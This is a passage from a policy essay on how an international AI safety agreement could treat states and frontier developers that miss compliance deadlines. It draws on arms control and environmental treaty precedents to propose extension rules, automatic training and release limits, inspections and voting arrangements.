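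Syria was treated more strictly than the United States. The Council adopted a destruction programme for Syria on 27 September 2013, seventeen days before the convention applied to it. In May 2026 the OPCW was still tracking Syria's monthly reports, although the declared chemicals removed in 2014 had all been destroyed. The United States had reported on its late weapons only at the Council's regular sessions. But Syria had used chemical weapons and hidden some of them, so its case doesn't show how members would have treated a weak state that was merely late.

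Iran accused the United States of trying to create "another discriminatory system", and weaker states have reason to worry about unequal enforcement. Chayes and Chayes, quoted by Downs and colleagues, observe that sanctions usually work better against poor and politically weak countries, and that only major powers can impose them unilaterally. In 2006, the UN Security Council demanded that North Korea reverse its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. It could not have made a similar demand of the United States over its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, because the United States could have vetoed it. Power was not the only difference between the two cases, since North Korea had also just tested a nuclear weapon.

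Power seems to have mattered more for changing the terms than for getting more time to comply. Belarus and Russia both missed the 1995 deadline under the European treaty, but Belarus received German aid while Russia received higher limits. A weak state that openly exceeded its limits would probably have had less success than Russia.

Ukraine comes closest to testing this. Its wartime suspension of the landmine treaty drew legal objections but no penalty. Many governments sympathised with Ukraine because Russia had invaded it, and they might have shown less restraint toward a weak state without such support.

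## How an AI agreement could provide for lateness

Koplow wants future disarmament treaties to make states hurry without demanding the impossible or endangering the whole treaty when a delay is unavoidable. An AI agreement would need the same balance, but it would be harder to achieve. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could wait eleven years for the United States because its remaining weapons sat in guarded depots, whereas a frontier developer that is late with a safety duty could keep selling and improving the systems the duty covers.

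### Why delay matters more

Unlike old mustard gas shells, which cost money to guard, a new AI model earns money for its developer. The developer could therefore gain more from delay each month than it lost from a critical report. Its home government might not object if the delay kept the company ahead of foreign rivals.

AI also advances while a party is late. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter doubles every nine months. At that pace, by the time a party carries out its duty *t* months late, the world is adding $2^{t/9}$ times as much capacity each quarter as it was on the due date. Epoch AI also finds that the largest single AI data centre has grown faster, doubling in capacity every seven months since August 2024.

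| Delay | Growth in new capacity per quarter | Growth of the largest data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 6.3 times | 10.8 times |

These figures measure growth in hardware, which is only a rough guide to danger. The first column covers only new chips, not those already in use. Neither column shows how much capacity the late developer has, how much of it goes into training, or how much more the developer can get out of the same chips with better algorithms and data. Growth may also slow, since new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since. Even so, an audit that was due a year ago could describe systems the developer has already replaced. A late party should therefore have to deliver an audit of the systems it has on the day it finishes.

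States would sign an AI treaty, but companies would do much of the work of complying. If OpenAI missed a deadline, the American government would have to answer for it, as the Chinese government would for Zhipu. A state might pass the necessary law on time but fail to enforce it, or its companies might be willing to comply before it has passed any law. A company can also spread its work across borders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) considers a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Its draft treaty makes each state responsible for preventing its part of any banned research.

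It is also harder to tell when the work is finished. Inspectors can count destroyed shells, but they have to interpret the results of a safety test. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that changing the wording of a test can significantly change a model's result. They also quote the British government's AI safety institute, which does not think that current tests can certify a system as safe. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more hopeful and argue that rules can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That is most plausible for duties with a visible result, such as registering chips or filing an auditor's report. A treaty can sensibly set dates for these, but a date for making a model "safe" would lead to long disputes about whether the developer had met it.

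### What published proposals say about missed dates

Researchers have written far more about catching violators than about handling a party that is openly late. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) leaves both enforcement and withdrawal outside its scope. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions how governments should respond to violations and what steps they should take to escalate. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the technical measures in eight proposals but not the institutions that would use them. They also find that enforcement gets harder as the computing power needed for a violation falls, which is another reason to worry about delay.

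The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. Their treaty would ban the largest training runs, and the United States and China would lead it. It contains several short deadlines:

- Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state must find all its clusters of more than 16 top-end AI chips, register them and move them into declared facilities.
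- It must update the register at least every 90 days.
- It must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.
- If another state raises a concern, it must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation.

The article with the 120-day deadline has no extension rule, although Scher and colleagues give a reason to expect honest delays. They think governments could locate the large data centres in days or weeks, but moving the chips could take longer because some countries might first have to build somewhere to put them. They also mention a staged alternative, in which states would declare and consolidate data centres with more than 100,000 top-end chips in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors could then start with the sites that matter most, but a dishonest government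 would have more time to hide small ones.

The draft is weakest when a major power is late. Its Executive Council, which at first has only the United States and China as members, can order extra monitoring, require a violator to give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the council acts by consensus, so either country could block a decision about itself. The draft also lets any state act alone, even by sabotage or military force as a last resort, if it has credible evidence of banned work towards superintelligence. Registering chips four months late might not count as such evidence, and even if it did, a military attack in response would be reckless. The draft needs more responses that the late party cannot veto and that stop short of an attack.

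It does contain one useful automatic rule. If inspectors cannot yet monitor a chip factory, the factory must stop making AI chips until they can. This gives the owner a strong reason to let monitoring begin, without anyone having to vote on a penalty.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which national AI safety institutes would test powerful models during development, and states would have to pause a model's development if an institute judged its risk unacceptable. Their outline is ambiguous about what happens if an institute has not finished its tests. It says that institutes "should be convinced" that a model is acceptable, which suggests that an unfinished test should count against the developer, but it requires a pause only after a negative finding. A treaty would have to choose one rule, because if only a negative finding led to a pause, a developer could keep training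 by cooperating slowly with the tests.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys arms control and environmental treaties and finds none with specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. It recommends that limits on AI training last five years while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax them. If the members cannot agree on the organisation's conditions by then, they may extend the limits by two years or let them end. A member that wants the limits to end could therefore block agreement and wait. Finke also warns about late paperwork. New national plans under the Paris Agreement on climate change were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September.

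The proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct, so that a member can respond if a country outside the treaty starts to catch up. MIRI's draft requires twelve months, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Short notice would be dangerous in a treaty that penalises lateness, because a late party could escape the penalties by leaving. The penalties should continue until the notice period ends, however long it is.

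### Nine provisions

An AI agreement could require each member state to ensure that every frontier developer on its territory files a completed outside audit of its safeguards by a set date. The table gives possible terms for handling lateness. The numbers are illustrative, but they are in months because a delay of several years would defeat the purpose.

| Provision | Wording in outline |
|---|---|
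| Interim milestones | Each developer hires an accredited auditor nine months before the deadline and gives it access six months before |
| Duty to warn | A developer that expects to be late reports this at once, and at least three months ahead; a warning is not a breach |
| Extension | A panel may grant the time strictly needed, up to six months in total, if the developer could not reasonably have avoided the delay |
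| Automatic conditions | After a missed date without an extension, the developer reports monthly, admits inspectors and works to a completion date that the panel sets |
| Limits while late | Until it files, with or without an extension, a developer releases no more capable model and starts no training run larger than its largest so far; after three months without an extension, it starts no large run at all |
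| Inspectors' reports | Inspectors tell all members each month what the late developer has done and how long they think the rest will take |
| Voting | Two thirds of the members can decide; the late developer's home state has no vote and no seat on the panel |
| Help | A common pool lends experts to parties that cannot find them, as long as those parties keep reporting |
| Other parties' conduct | The others continue their own duties; if the home state does not enforce the limits, they may vote to bar the developer's new models from their markets |

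An AI agreement could set milestones before the final deadline, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. Russia was late in reaching the first one, which gave other members years of warning. Progress toward an audit has no natural unit like tonnes of weapons destroyed, however, and claims about the percentage completed can mislead, as they did for the American plutonium plant. Milestones for AI should therefore be events that outsiders can confirm, such as a signed contract. Even then, a developer can sign a contract and do little afterward.

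In May 1995, Russia told the other members of the ozone treaty that it might miss the deadline, which was about seven months away. The warning gave them time to plan. American officials were more guarded about their chemical weapons deadline, partly because admitting early that they might miss it could have counted as a breach. The clause addresses that risk by protecting anyone who gives a warning. This protection gives a developer that wants to hide its plans no reason to come forward, so the panel should normally refuse an extension to a developer that gave no warning.

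The extension rule combines the strict-need test of the Convention on Cluster Munitions with the firm cap of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any cap may prove too short, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's did for the United States and Russia. Its members then had to improvise, but in the AI agreement the automatic conditions would take effect when the extension ran out.

The OPCW's 2011 decision is the model for the conditions that should apply after a developer misses a date. It stated that the new plans and reports did not replace any of the convention's existing requirements. An AI agreement should state the same, so that a late developer cannot offer a monthly report in place of its other duties. It should also let the panel set the new completion date, because Russia set its own under the OPCW decision and later postponed it by five years. These conditions can apply only if somebody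 can establish that the developer missed the original date, which would be difficult for a duty as vague as the White House accord's "minimum internal standards".

The limits on training and release are the most important of the nine, because they reduce what a developer gains by waiting. The closest precedent is in shipping, where ports could detain an oil tanker that lacked the right certificate. But "more capable" is much harder to define than a tanker's ballast tank, and a developer could improve its current model in small steps and deny that any of them was a new release. The size of a training run is easier to measure but doesn't reflect progress in algorithms. Each limit covers some of the other's gaps. With only a release limit, for example, a developer could keep a new model private and use it for its own research.

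A late party's own forecasts are often wrong, so the clause has inspectors make their own estimate. Companies will worry about their secrets. MIRI's draft partly addresses this for monitored training runs, where inspectors would see the code and data on site, their access would be logged, and they could take no data away. Even with full access, inspectors may struggle to predict how long it will take to fix a fault that an audit has just found.

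The ozone treaty's members adopted conditions for Russia over its objection, and 101 states outvoted Iran on chemical weapons. Voting works less well in a small agreement. If only the United States and China belonged and the late party could not vote, its rival alone would decide, which neither government would accept. If both could vote, each would have a veto, as in the plutonium agreement. An AI agreement therefore needs other members independent enough to vote against either power. Even then, a large state that loses a vote may ignore it.

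Help is useful only to a party that wants to comply. An AI fund could pay in stages, as the donors did for Russia's CFC factories. Governments may need help more than the leading companies do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them relatively well organised but weaker at testing and verification. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for regional institutes to serve states that have none of their own. A rich developer should pay for any experts it borrows, because otherwise it could get a cheap audit by being late.

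The last provision stops one party's lateness from excusing everyone else's. In 2011, for example, NATO members began withholding data from Russia but kept to the treaty's limits on their own forces. They could do this because a few more Russian tanks did not make those limits pointless. An AI developer that is late to comply might gain such a large lead that other governments would stop restraining their own companies. The provision can delay that reaction, but governments will not keep a promise of restraint when it leaves them at a large and growing disadvantage.

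### One shortage and one refusal

Suppose two developers in different member states are late under these terms. Developer A cannot find an auditor, while Developer B can but would rather spend the time on a new model. An audit takes five months. The table counts months from the deadline.

| Month | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | Has asked every accredited auditor; none can start before month −1. Misses the first milestone and reports why | Has two offers and accepts neither. Misses the same milestone and blames a shortage |
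| −8 | The agreement's staff check the auditors' bookings and confirm the shortage. The common pool lends A two security experts | The same bookings show the two offers. B declines help from the pool |
| −3 | Warns that it will be late and asks for four more months | Sends no warning |
| −2 | The panel grants three months, because the borrowed experts have saved one | Has no extension |
| −1 | The auditor starts work | No change |
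| 0 | Is late but not in breach. Limits on training and release begin | Is in breach. The same limits begin, along with monthly reports and inspections |
| 1 | Inspectors report that the audit is on schedule | Proposes to finish in month 12. Inspectors find an auditor who is free, and the panel sets month 6 |
| 2 | Postpones a new model | Releases its new model, and its government does nothing |
| 3 | Files the audit. The limits end | The ban on all large training runs begins. The other states vote to keep the new model out of their markets |
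| 4 | No further duties | Its government gives way and orders it to withdraw the model. B hires an auditor |
| 6 | – | Misses the panel's date. The conditions continue |
| 9 | – | Files an audit that covers the new model. The limits end, but the breach stays on its record for future requests |

Nine months before the deadline, the two developers look alike because each has missed a milestone and blames a shortage, but the auditors' bookings show how they differ. Good faith is easier to judge when a third party holds the evidence, so the agreement should require auditors to keep such records and share them with the agreement's staff.

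The limits on release should apply whatever the reason for a delay, because an unaudited model is equally risky either way. The reason should decide whether a developer is in breach and how closely inspectors watch it. A may still feel badly treated, because it did everything it reasonably could and had to postpone a model for at least a month. If every developer faced the same shortage, the timetable would be at fault, and the members would do better to change the date for everyone, as the EU did when its standards were late.

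B's case shows how much enforcement depends on B's own government. Suppose the new model earns $200 million a month after costs, including $80 million from other member states. If B were fined $50 million a month, it would still be $150 million a month better off than if it had waited. Losing access to the other states' markets would cost B more, but B would still make $120 million a month. Only a ban enforced by its own government would take away the whole gain. In the example, that government backs down after two months. A government that has a huge domestic market and badly wants to win might not, and the agreement would then have no stronger response short of suspension or wider sanctions.

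The delay itself also matters because the world adds computing capacity faster over time. At Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time, the world would be adding about 1.3 times as much capacity per quarter when A filed, and twice as much when B filed, as it was at the deadline.

### Does planning for delay encourage it?

A developer that knows it can ask for six more months may plan to use them. Experience with the landmine treaty supports this objection, since extensions have become routine and Britain did not start clearing the Falkland Islands before its first deadline.

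Refusing all extensions would not solve the problem. The landmine treaty allows no extensions for destroying stockpiles, yet Greece is still late and faces no penalty for waiting. States that get extensions for clearing land usually have to do little more than write a request. The proposed limits would make an extension burdensome for a developer about to release a model or begin a larger training run.

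These conditions would burden a developer much less if it released its newest model a week before the deadline, started its next big training run the same day and then asked for a six-month extension during which it had planned nothing new anyway. The EU's exemption for older high-risk systems creates a similar temptation to launch early. An agreement could reduce this temptation by applying the training limit from the day of the warning, requiring the audit to cover models already on sale and charging a monthly fee for every extension. A patient developer could still gain some advantage, so the panel would need to look closely at the timing of each request.

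### Would powerful states refuse to join?

Automatic limits might discourage the countries that matter most from joining. A government that sees AI as vital to its security will hesitate to let foreign inspectors trigger a ban on its leading company's training runs. Writing about the chemical weapons case, Koplow observed that the best remedies may also be the hardest to obtain. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty they propose does not yet exist.

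Governments might find the limits acceptable. When they sign, they often expect to meet their deadlines, as American officials did over chemical weapons. A government that expects this may see automatic limits mainly as protection against its rivals. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research that found treaties more effective when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. That evidence is only suggestive, because states may accept enforcement more readily in treaties they already expect to benefit from.

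Anadolu's *OpenAI propozon kufizime për superinteligjencën për të ruajtur kontrollin njerëzor* reported on 1 December 2026 that OpenAI had proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. This resembles a ban on larger training runs until an audit is complete. But OpenAI has not agreed to let anyone else enforce such a rule, and a leading company may favour limits that it expects to meet before its competitors do.

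Negotiators could soften the limits without making them optional. Under world trade rules, a ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it. An AI agreement could similarly impose the limits automatically but let two thirds of the members lift them for a particular developer. The late party would then have to win votes for relief, and the others would not need the courage to punish it. Negotiators could also apply only the release limit in the first year and add the training limits once inspectors had shown they could protect company secrets.

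If a major power still refused, the reporting and inspection clauses would be worth keeping on their own, because they would at least show everyone who was late. They would probably be enough for duties that are easy to meet, such as registering chips. For a duty that held back a profitable model, the other governments should assume that the date might slip and avoid making their own safety depend on that date.
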